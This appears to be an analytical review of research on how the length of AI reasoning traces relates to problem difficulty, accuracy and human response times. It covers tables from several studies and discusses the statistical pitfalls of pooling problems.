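OpenAI says its current models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Du and colleagues independently tested models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026, but they report results by subject, not difficulty. The table gives average tokens per problem, including the final answer, with accuracy in brackets.

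| Model | Coding | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 1,739 (96.7%) | 4,043 (85.0%) | 6,723 (80.0%) |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 4,501 (100%) | 11,962 (87.5%) | 19,115 (85.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,878 (85.0%) | 6,076 (85.0%) | 11,406 (81.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7,187 (88.3%) | 27,217 (70.0%) | 41,964 (88.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,723 (86.7%) | 1,934 (70.0%) | 4,130 (72.0%) |

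In all five rows, length varies considerably between subjects. GPT-5.5 fits the company's description well, since it used the most tokens in the subject where it failed most often. The Claude models fit less well: Opus 4.7 was equally accurate in coding and science but used three times as many tokens in science, and Opus 4.6 used the most tokens in mathematics, where it was nearly as accurate as in coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest accuracy in science and used the fewest tokens there. There are only 40 science problems, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

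A mathematics problem may need more written steps than a coding problem that the model gets wrong equally often. If so, trace length is a better guide to the kind of work a problem requires than to the model's chance of getting it wrong.

The absolute length of a trace depends heavily on the model and its settings. Opus 4.6 wrote about four times as much as Opus 4.7 in every subject, though their overall accuracy was similar. Raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from medium to extra high roughly tripled the length of its traces in every subject. A 7,000-token trace on a coding problem would be typical for Opus 4.6 but nearly four times the average for Opus 4.7.

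### What would reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement could come from testing different ranges of difficulty. Suppose a model averages 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 6,000 and 3,000 tokens on seven increasingly hard versions of a puzzle. A study of the first five versions would find a Spearman correlation of 1 between difficulty and length, and a study of the last three would find −1. Using all seven would give 0.54. The Apple team's puzzles extended well past the point where the models it tested failed, whereas OckBench leaves out the problems that nearly every model fails.

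The model matters too, since several of the models in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* kept writing longer traces even on problems they almost always failed. Whether trace length peaks, and at what difficulty, may depend on how each company trained its model to handle problems it can't solve. A model that has learned to stop early instead of continuing will have short traces on the hardest problems.

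The same traces can also give different results depending on how difficulty is defined. In River Crossing, the length of Gemini's responses has little relationship to the number of pairs but a clear one to failure. On the three sets of mathematics problems in Chen and colleagues' study, R1's traces get longer as school level rises, even though its failure rate barely changes. Length therefore does not always follow either failure rate or problem size.

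A more decisive experiment would give several models the same problems, from trivial to practically impossible, with a cap on trace length high enough that few attempts reach it. It would compare trace length with the number of steps, the failure rate and human response time, and report solved and failed attempts separately. It would include both larger versions of the same problem and unrelated problems, since a model can be very consistent across sizes of one problem but erratic across unrelated ones.

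## Trace length and human response times

Human response times measure a problem's difficulty independently of the model, whereas a model's failure rate comes from the same attempts whose length is being studied. If people take 20 seconds to solve one syllogism and 6 seconds to solve another, researchers can check whether any given model also writes a longer reasoning trace for the first.

### The seven-task study

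De Varda and Fedorenko's study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, began as a preprint on four kinds of reasoning and covered seven tasks by the time the journal PNAS published it in November 2025. The researchers timed people on a set of problems, gave the same problems to DeepSeek-R1 and counted the tokens in its traces. One task came from the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, reused the other six and give these details:

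| Task | Problems | People | Human accuracy | R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | 84 | 60 | 96.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | the same 60 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100% |
| Relational reasoning (A is above B, B is above C) | 84 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

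Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang, who used the same six tasks in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, cite two main results from the original study. Within a task, the correlation between R1's trace length and human response time averaged 0.57. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between each task's average trace length and average response time was 0.97. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, De Varda and colleagues also replicated their findings in five other open-weight reasoning models.

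A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response time within a typical task. The highest correlation Wang found on visual grid puzzles was much lower, at 0.30. R1 seldom got these problems wrong, so long failed attempts are unlikely to explain much of the 0.57 correlation.

R1's reasoning training may also explain only a small part of the match with human response times. When Hu and colleagues ran the six tasks themselves, the average correlation with human times was 0.64 for R1 and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model behind it. A conventional model that writes out its working can therefore match human times fairly well.

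### What seven averages can show

The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points. The standard formula still gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 1, so chance is less of a concern than the choice of tasks. The formula treats the seven tasks as a random sample of all reasoning tasks, which they are not. They range from short sums to ARC grids, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

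One extreme task can produce most of such a correlation. If people average 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 seconds on six tasks, and a model averages 500, 300, 400, 400, 300 and 500 tokens, the correlation is zero. If a seventh task takes people 60 seconds and the model 5,000 tokens, the correlation rises to 0.98, or 0.84 using logarithms of both quantities. In the real study, MIT News reports, ARC took people the most time and models the most tokens, while arithmetic took the least of both.

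ARC can't be the whole explanation, though. Hu and Wang left it out, tested two other models and still found a correlation of about 0.89 across the remaining six tasks. With six points, the same formula gives an interval from about 0.3 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be much lower.

The tasks also differ in many ways besides how much reasoning they need. A story about causes takes longer to read than an arithmetic problem, and it gives a model more to restate. An ARC grid gives a person a lot to look at, and a model that reads it as text may have to copy out many cells. Any such difference that raises both average response time and average trace length contributes to the correlation, and seven tasks are too few to separate these influences statistically.

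Averaging also hides how loosely trace length and human response time are related on single problems. If a model's traces on relational problems varied from 300 to 3,000 tokens with little relation to how long people take, the task average would not show it. The within-task figure of 0.57 is therefore more relevant for interpreting a single long trace.

### Changing the length instead of measuring it

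PNAS published three letters criticising the study, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. In one letter, Vankov and colleagues objected that the study had treated a correlation as causal. To test this, they tried to change the trace length by running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at settings from no trace to high effort. Accuracy barely changed on five. They also looked at 12 sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same amount for both.

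They argue that if the correlation reflected a real similarity to human reasoning, longer traces should have improved the model's accuracy and shorter ones should have reduced it. This doesn't quite follow, because a model could write more on harder problems without needing the extra text. Similarly, someone who takes two seconds to add 8 and 7 won't do any better with ten, but we can still infer something about the sum's difficulty from the time they took.

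The experiment is stronger evidence against treating trace length as a measure of effort in the strict sense. If a model does about as well with no trace, most of the tokens in its usual trace can't have been necessary. Trace length could still track difficulty, but it would be a poor measure of useful work.

The letter also includes a trace from another model, Qwen3-32B, to illustrate the problem. Hu and Wang describe the complaint as being about long traces for trivial questions such as 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and capture important dimensions of problem complexity. Like Hu and Wang, they explain 2 + 2 as a floor effect, meaning that length rises with complexity but such sums are at the very bottom of the scale.

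That answer is reasonable for the correlation. If a model began every trace with the same 200 tokens of preamble, its response to 2 + 2 would look far too long, but the preamble wouldn't change the order of the problems by length. The finding about one-digit and two-digit sums is harder to dismiss this way, because people found one group harder and the model's traces hardly differed in length.

### Effort settings and the correlation

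Hu and Wang also asked whether trace length matches human response times better or worse when a model has more room to reason. They considered that more effort might steadily improve the match, that a medium setting might give the best match, or that the setting might make no difference. They ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on the six tasks at low, medium and high effort.

The effort setting made almost no difference to the correlation between trace length and human response times. Every within-task correlation was positive, from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model, and each changed little across the three settings. The correlation across tasks was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

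Hu and Wang tested for a difference with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect as if it had one. By convention, a ratio below three is inconclusive. Hu and Wang acknowledge this and rely more on how similar the averages were. That is fair, since a difference too small to see in those averages would hardly matter.

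A more serious problem is that the settings barely changed the length of the traces. Length hardly changed on arithmetic problems, and the changes on relational and consistency problems were larger but still small compared with the differences between tasks. If a model writes nearly the same amount at every setting, its correlation with human times will hardly change. Hu and Wang themselves say that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to alter length.

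They treat this as a separate finding: the setting acts as an upper limit, and training has already determined how the model divides its tokens between problems. That may be true of these two models. But changing the setting had too little effect to support their further argument that a coincidental correlation would have been unlikely to survive the change. GPT-5.5 would allow a better test, since raising its effort from medium to extra-high roughly triples the length of its responses.

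The same weakness affects part of Vankov and colleagues' experiment, which used one of the same models. Their comparison of low, medium and high effort probably reveals little about the effect of longer traces. The condition with no trace is much more informative.

### Small differences between sums

Hu and Wang's better evidence comes from arithmetic. Following de Varda and colleagues' reply to Vankov, they compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, no carrying against carrying, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. They made each comparison separately for problems in numerals and in words, and for each of two models, giving 16 comparisons at each effort setting.

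The harder sums got longer traces in all 16 comparisons at low effort, all 16 at medium and 15 of 16 at high. The exception was one-digit against two-digit sums written in words, where gpt-oss-20b showed practically no difference in trace length. The three settings produced nearly the same arithmetic traces, so the total of 47 out of 48 is closer to one set of 16 comparisons repeated three times than to 48 independent comparisons.

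A model could also pass some of the comparisons without responding to difficulty. A sum with three numbers takes longer to read and copy out than a sum with two, so a model could write more about it for that reason alone. The same is true of two-digit numbers. Carrying is more informative because it doesn't change the length of the question. For example, 27 + 15 needs a carry and 23 + 14 does not, but they are the same length.

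People were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the sums were written in numerals, but not when they were written in words. The traces of gpt-oss-120b were also reliably longer for carries in numerals at all three settings. The traces of gpt-oss-20b did not show the effect clearly, and with both models combined, the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Hu and Wang argue that a general tendency to write too much would not reproduce such a specific pattern.

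This counts against the idea that length reflects only wordiness or the length of the question. The evidence for a matching difference between numerals and words is weaker, because an effect that is significant in one format but not the other may be about the same size in both. The carry effect also has a fairly ordinary explanation. Anyone who writes out 27 + 15 by the school method records an extra step, and a model that learned from human solutions will tend to record it too.

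These results can be reconciled with Vankov's 12 sums, because a difference in length may be consistent in direction but so small that the two averages look alike. If so, these models respond to an extra digit, but much less than people do.

### Traces as scaffolding

Yueqing Hu wrote another of the letters before working on the effort study. In it, Hu raised the concern that a trace may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce what comes next without faithfully representing the computation that leads to the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces needn't be faithful to account for how much effort human thinking takes. When psychologists ask people to think aloud while solving a problem, what people say isn't a transparent record of their thinking either.

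The reply works for token counts, just as a stopwatch can time someone who gives a muddled account of their reasoning. But it doesn't explain why the amount of text should track the effort of thinking if the text isn't the thinking. Perhaps every token gives the model another pass through its layers, whatever the token is. Or perhaps the model has learned from its training how much people usually write about each kind of problem. Either would produce a correlation, but a longer trace would mean that the model had used more computation to reach the answer only if the first explanation is right.

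The study by Hu and colleagues bears on the second possibility because it tested models that had learned to reason by imitation. These were six models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues compared them with six conventional models of the same sizes and families, which they prompted to think step by step.

| Models | Average within-task correlation with human times |
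|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six conventional models | 0.53 |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.34 |

The distilled models were slightly more accurate than the conventional ones (90.0% against 85.7% on average), but their trace lengths matched human times much less well. They had learned roughly how long R1's traces are on average, but not which problems get longer ones. Hu and colleagues compared trace lengths problem by problem within each task and found a correlation of only 0.32 between the distilled models and R1. The correlation with R1 was 0.39 for the conventional models, which had never trained on its traces, although this difference could be due to chance.

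Hu and colleagues explain the drop with what they call a linear inflation law, under which distillation multiplies the length of a model's output by about 2.44 however complex the problem is. The figure also depends on accuracy, because they divided each model's average token count by the share of problems it got right. A model that averages 600 tokens and gets 80% right, for example, scores 750. They then fitted a straight line through the scores of the distilled models and their conventional counterparts, which gave a slope of 2.44.

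Such a multiplier can't be the reason the correlation fell. If distillation made every response exactly 2.44 times as long, the correlation with human times would not change at all, because

log(2.44 × C) = log 2.44 + log C

where C is the original number of tokens, and adding the same constant to every value leaves a correlation as it was. The distilled models must have lengthened some responses much more than others, in ways that had little to do with how long people take. A line fitted to averages doesn't reveal this.

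Part of the drop may also be noise. Hu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, so each problem had only one trace per model. Greedy decoding can also make reasoning models repeat themselves in loops. If small distilled models are especially prone to this, a few very long traces could lower their correlations even if their typical trace lengths tracked difficulty reasonably well.

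These results provide evidence both for and against Vankov and colleagues' suggestion that models simply reproduce a pattern from training data in which harder problems have longer solutions. The distilled models were trained on R1's traces, whose lengths match human times well, but failed to pick up the pattern, which suggests that it is not so easy to learn by imitation. However, the conventional models showed the pattern without the kind of reinforcement learning on reasoning that R1 went through, so Hu and colleagues' conclusion that human-like allocation emerges from such training doesn't account for them. R1 is also the only model in Hu and colleagues' study that clearly had this training, so the evidence for their general claim is narrow.

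### Controlling for the length of the question

Neither of Hu's two studies adjusts its correlations for how long each problem takes to read. Henry Arthur made this adjustment in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation when the evidence is inconclusive. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver decides which explanation is more likely: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance.

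Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form gives few clues to its difficulty. With syllogisms, a model might have learned that certain patterns of "all", "some" and "not" are hard, and write more whenever one appears. The wording of the Alec item doesn't mark it as easy or difficult. The experiment used 160 such items, and 120 people answered 40 each. The two explanations in each item differed in length by at most one word.

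Prompt length alone could account for about 45% of the variation in response time. After adjusting both measures for it, Arthur found these correlations between trace length and response time:

| Model | Correlation after adjusting for prompt length |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
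| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 |

All eight are statistically significant, so reading alone doesn't explain the link between trace length and human response time, but the link is modest for most models. R1's trace length accounts for about 11% of the variation that remains after the adjustment. The gap between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the only conventional model in the test, could be due to chance, so here too it is unclear how much reasoning training adds.

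The correlations changed little when Arthur counted only the items the model answered correctly, so failed attempts don't explain them. But people and models tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items R1 answered correctly and did no better than guessing on items it got wrong. If trace length and response time both rise on confusing items, ambiguity in the stories may explain part of the correlations.

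Those figures come from one trace per item. Arthur then ran three of the models many times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and averaged the lengths. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. R1's rose only slightly, to 0.37, which could be chance. The change in decoding method may also have contributed to the increases. Still, a single trace is evidently a noisy measure of how much a model tends to write about a problem. For the two smaller models, the correlation took 18 or 19 runs to stabilize.

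### Decisions without a right answer

*AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) compared people and models on a judgement task. US adults saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a platform's rules. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 were given the same task and the same images. Davidson removed a small number of implausibly fast or slow responses, which left nearly 30,000 pairs.

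People took longer over pairs on which the models used more reasoning tokens. For Grok 4, people took 1.24 seconds longer for each standard deviation increase in tokens, and the figures for the other two models were similar. This difference is small compared with the median decision time of 11.2 seconds. But each time is one person's response to one pair, not an average over many people as in Arthur's study, and individual times vary for many reasons that no model could predict.

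Davidson built each post from randomly chosen features, including the author's identity, the topic, swearing and slurs. People took about 4.5 seconds longer on pairs in which both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, and each model used at least one standard deviation more tokens. Because these matches occurred at random, the matching itself must have caused the increases.

A slur largely decides the question when only one post contains one, but when both do, the person or model has to weigh other things. In Gemini's traces, the only ones Davidson could read, the model typically noted that both posts broke the rules and then turned to details such as who wrote each post or how many people had engaged with it.

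Matching pairs raised token use by about 60% of the median for Gemini, 100% for o3 and 280% for Grok. Gemini used the most tokens when both posts contained a generic insult, while people were slowest when neither post was offensive or both contained anti-white language.

Davidson suggests that moderators could use long traces to pick out cases for human review. The results give this some support, since a long trace often meant that the obvious cue hadn't settled the case. But the study had no correct answers to check against, so it can't show that models make more mistakes on cases with long traces.

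### A shared order and a shared process

In the remaining PNAS letter, Marin Dujmović argues that two systems can behave alike without working alike. According to Hu and Wang, the letter uses the analogy of a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel farther, for instance, but that doesn't show that they move by the same mechanism.

In their reply, de Varda and colleagues called the match an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. They placed it at the rational level, which concerns what it makes sense for a system to do given its goals and limits, rather than the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps the system takes. A person and a model might both have good reason to put more effort into problems that need it, yet use entirely different methods.

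The claim in this form leaves little to dispute, and Hu and Wang accept Dujmović's point too. The original study was more ambitious. Vankov and colleagues say it used the results to challenge the view that human-like thinking requires an architecture built on symbols. They answer that researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models process symbols internally, so even a perfect match with human times wouldn't settle the question. De Varda and Fedorenko told MIT News that they still want to find out whether the models represent information as the brain does.

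The correlations support the claim that problems that take people longer also tend to get longer traces. This holds for several models, for tasks from arithmetic to content moderation, and after adjusting for the length of the question. But a similar ordering reveals little about process. Suppose one person adds numbers in columns and another counts up in ones. Both take longer over 256 + 378 than over 12 + 13, but 4,000 + 5,000 is trivial in columns and very slow by counting. Problems on which two methods predict different orders are therefore much more revealing than additional problems on which they agree.

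In visual search, people find a red shape among green ones almost instantly, however many green ones there are. They take longer with each added item if the target differs only in its combination of features, such as a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones. The token counts of vision-language models likewise stay flat for the first kind of search and rise with the number of items for the second.

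But people slow down more per added item when the target is absent, which makes sense if they can stop once they find it but must otherwise keep looking. The models' traces lengthen more per item when the target is present. Wang also found that, on the same problem, reasoning models write more on the attempts they get wrong, while people spend less time on theirs.

One reasoning model, which itself determines whether to produce a trace, produced none for these searches. Its accuracy on them fell sharply, showing a difficulty that a count of reasoning tokens would have missed.

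## Longer and shorter attempts at the same problem

When attempts at the same problem differ in length, the problem's difficulty can't explain the difference. Comparing them can show whether longer attempts are more or less likely to succeed, which matters when deciding how far to trust a long trace. Many published figures don't show this because they mix attempts at different problems.

### How mixing problems can mislead

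Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two problems, and length has no effect on success at either one.

| Problem | Average length | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens | 90 | 10 |
| Hard | 10,000 tokens | 30 | 70 |

Across the pooled attempts, the 120 right answers average 3,250 tokens and the 80 wrong ones average 8,875. Most of the wrong answers come from the hard problem, which is the only reason long traces look harmful.

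*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong across six mathematics datasets, especially those over 10,000 tokens. The datasets range from MATH problems to the much harder AIME, so pooling them could produce much of this pattern through differences in difficulty. Su and colleagues' strongest correlations between length and accuracy, around −0.7 on MATH, also come from comparing different questions.

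### Failed attempts by people and by models

Wang reanalysed the data from de Varda and Fedorenko's study of human response times, using a regression that gives each problem its own baseline. On the visual grid puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. The models' successful traces were about 24% shorter than their failed ones.

When Wang analysed people and models together, the effect of success on the natural log of length was 0.66 lower for models than for people (the interaction term). The ratio of successful to failed length was therefore about half as large for models. For example, if people's successful attempts took 1.3 times as long as their failed ones, the models' successful traces would be about 0.7 times as long as their failed ones.

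Overall, the models' failed traces were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones. On the same puzzle, they were only about 1.3 times as long, so most of the overall gap seems to come from differences between puzzles.

People's failures were often short because some people gave up early. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halved the time difference between success and failure. But the slow failures show that people sometimes work hard on a puzzle and still get it wrong.

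Results for intuitive reasoning were in the same direction, although the difference for people was not statistically significant. The exception was relational reasoning, where successful attempts were longer than failed ones by about 52% for people and 36% for models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. In the joint analysis, however, models' successful traces were about 39% shorter than their failed ones.

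The reversal probably comes from the joint method, which gives people and models a shared baseline for each problem. The data included more than 13,000 human attempts but only 348 traces, so human times largely determined that baseline. If trace length rises more steeply with difficulty than human time does, traces on hard problems, which models tend to fail, will look too long for their baseline. The separate analysis avoids this flaw, but each model made only five to eight errors, so neither result is secure. The same flaw could exaggerate the −0.66 figure for visual puzzles, though the separate analyses of those puzzles point in the same direction as the joint one.

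Another limitation is that each model contributed only one attempt per problem, so the model results compare attempts by different models. R1 might solve a puzzle with a short trace while QwQ-32B fails it with a long one. Perhaps that puzzle is unusually hard for QwQ, which would write a long trace and fail every time. The pattern could then appear even if no model wrote more when it failed a puzzle than when it solved the same one.

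### Repeated attempts by one model

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by collecting 20 attempts per question from each of four models. For every question, they compared the accuracy of the shortest attempt, the longest and one chosen at random. All three groups contain the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain a difference in accuracy between them. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of 30 competition mathematics problems.

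| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1 distilled into a 32B Qwen model | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-0528 (an updated R1) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest attempts did much worse than random ones, but for three of the four models, the shortest did only slightly better than random ones. On some individual benchmarks, the shortest did slightly worse. The evidence that unusually long attempts tend to fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that the shortest one is the best choice. Hassid and colleagues left out attempts that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, many of which were stuck in loops. Counting them as failures would probably have widened the gap.

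They also found that traces were up to 2.9 times as long on the hardest third of the mathematics problems as on the easiest third. So a model can write longer traces for harder problems and still do worse on its longer attempts at a given problem.

The pattern was weaker on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. R1-0528's right and wrong answers both averaged 17,900 tokens, and the other three models' right answers were slightly longer than their wrong ones. These averages pool the questions within each third. Guessing might explain this result, since there is no reason for a lucky guess to have a shorter trace than an unlucky one.

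Relative length can be useful even when a question's difficulty is unknown. Hassid and colleagues propose running several attempts in parallel and stopping the rest when the first one finishes. For Nemotron, this was as accurate as a majority vote over complete attempts and used up to 40% fewer tokens.

Two other studies with repeated attempts found an effect in the same direction. *ShorterBetter* (2025) gave two models distilled from R1 ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems, and kept only the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

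In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from ten models, including R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy from those of its individual traces, then correlated the differences. Longer traces were less accurate for most models, in both mathematics and science. In mathematics, the relationship was clearest on harder problems. Some DeepSeek models were occasionally more accurate on easier problems when they wrote more.

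Attempts can also be too short. Su and colleagues ranked each model's ten attempts at a question by length and calculated accuracy at each rank. Every rank includes the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks. On GSM8K, the distilled R1 model was most accurate on its fourth-shortest attempts, and DeepScaleR on its second-shortest. On MATH, the R1 model was most accurate on its second-shortest attempts, and DeepScaleR on its shortest. Accuracy then fell as attempts got longer, although the study's token cap probably caused some of the failures among the longest.

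He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that response length matters mainly on questions that a model solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. They tested three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH500, comparing the length of each response with the average length of correct responses to the same question. On partly solvable questions, accuracy was highest near that average or slightly below it. Length made little difference on easier or harder questions, partly because a model that nearly always succeeds or fails leaves little variation in accuracy for length to explain.

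The method probably produces some of the peak by itself. If a question has only three right answers, their lengths determine the average, so none of them can be many standard deviations from it. Wrong answers aren't limited in this way, so the right ones would cluster more closely around the centre even if both came from the same distribution of lengths.

### Accuracy by length in a pooled sample

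Some reasoning models seem to perform only slightly worse when their traces are longer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), four models attempted each of 150 MATH problems three times. The researchers sorted each model's 450 traces into ten equal groups by length.

| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
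| R1 distilled into a 7B Qwen model | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100% | 68.9% | 84.4% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that long traces indicate difficulty in R1 and its distilled model, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking habitually writes long traces with almost no loss of accuracy. This understates the decline in Qwen's accuracy, which fell from 100% in the second-shortest tenth of its traces to 68.9% in the second-longest. Accuracy was fairly high again in the longest tenth, but each tenth has only 45 traces, so the recovery could be partly chance.

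The table also pools easy and hard problems. The longest tenth presumably contains more of the hard ones, so some of R1's decline would appear even if length had no effect on any single problem. Zhai and colleagues plot the results for each of MATH's five difficulty levels, but problems at the same level still vary in difficulty. With three attempts per problem, they could have compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, but they don't report that comparison.

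The token cap may explain some of the contrast between models. The stated cap was 8,192 tokens, and the longest tenth of traces from R1 and its distilled model averaged about 4,500 and 4,700 words. Mathematical text often needs well over one token per word, so some of those traces probably hit the cap before reaching an answer. Qwen3's longest tenth averaged 8,898 words, more than the stated cap would allow, so the cap evidently didn't apply to its traces in the same way.

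### Predicting success without reading the trace

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how well difficulty alone can predict which attempts succeed. The study uses AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each pair of attempts comes either from one problem or from two, so

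pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem.

In the invented example with two problems, suppose every attempt at the easy problem is shorter than every attempt at the hard one, and we predict that shorter attempts will succeed. About 31% of the pairs come from the same problem, and for these the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. For pairs from different problems, it is about 0.95. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81, which makes length look like a good predictor even though it contains no information about how an attempt at either problem is going.

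Real data can give an even higher AUROC. In a set of 192,315 published R1 traces on 91,573 problems, Bulut predicted each attempt's success from how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace or even the question, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

Other researchers have reported scores between 0.79 and 0.95 for probes, simple classifiers that predict success from a model's internal state. Bulut closely reconstructed one such result using the first four tokens of traces from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, and the probe scored 0.849 across 128 problems. When Bulut applied the same probe separately to each of 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, with 256 attempts at each, the average score was 0.496, about the level of chance. The probe had apparently detected which problem the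 model was working on, not whether the attempt would succeed.

The same reasoning applies to trace length. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC can't show that length is informative about an attempt beyond the difficulty of its problem. Researchers need either several attempts at each problem or a comparison with predictions based on the question alone.

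Later checks found that the early tokens did contain some information about individual attempts, mostly on three of the 22 problems. On two of these, successful attempts were four to six times as long as failed ones, with medians in one case of 2,364 characters for failed attempts and 15,321 for successful ones. The model sometimes answered these problems wrongly after very little reasoning, so picking the shortest attempt would have been a poor strategy.

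### Continuing a trace or starting again

A long attempt may succeed because its earlier text led the model to a solution it couldn't otherwise have found, or only because it had enough tokens. Bulut tested these explanations with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems. Bulut cut each trace at various points, let the model continue from each point four times with up to 1,024 more reasoning tokens, and compared these continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total budget. For example, a trace cut at 2,048 tokens and then continued was compared with fresh attempts given 3,072.

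In many traces, most continuations succeeded after a certain point. Without the fresh attempts for comparison, this looked like a breakthrough, but it could just be the point at which the remaining work fitted into 1,024 tokens. Of the 178 combinations of model and problem, only one met the study's criteria for a trace whose earlier text helped more than a fresh start. The continuations had to succeed at least three-quarters of the time and beat fresh attempts by at least 50 percentage points, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens had to fall short of the same success rate.

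Continuing from the earlier text could still save tokens. Bulut looked more closely at 13 of Ministral's traces that did well when continued from the last point tested. In the nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, continuing always beat starting again, by a median of 31 percentage points. With a larger budget, fresh attempts reached the required success rate in 11 of the 13 cases. Bulut chose these traces because their continuations succeeded, so the results are weak evidence of how useful a typical long trace is.

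The two models also failed for different reasons. On the problems in the final set that weren't solvable almost immediately, Ministral's fresh attempts reliably solved none with 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192, so its failed attempts may just have needed more tokens. Gemma stayed at 10–12% whether it had 1,024 tokens or 8,192.

### Why failed attempts run long

One explanation is that a model can stop once it finds a convincing answer, but otherwise has to continue or give up. If models rarely give up, their failed attempts will tend to be long even if the extra text does no harm. Wang suggests that models keep writing as long as training has led them to treat another step as worthwhile, whereas people weigh the chance of success against their time and effort. Ministral's results show that continuing can be sensible, since more tokens often led to a solution.

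Persistence can also reduce accuracy. Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to diagram the steps in each model's reasoning traces and mark the abandoned ones. The share of abandoned steps predicted failure in all ten models, more consistently than length did. Removing abandoned branches from incorrect traces raised accuracy substantially, so dead ends seem to mislead a model even after it has moved on from them.

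Some long failed traces are partly repetitive. Wang found that on relational problems, the rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in failed traces than in successful ones of a given length. On visual puzzles, failed traces weren't more repetitive, but they contained more expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "hmm". Hassid and colleagues excluded unfinished traces, so endless loops can't explain their results.

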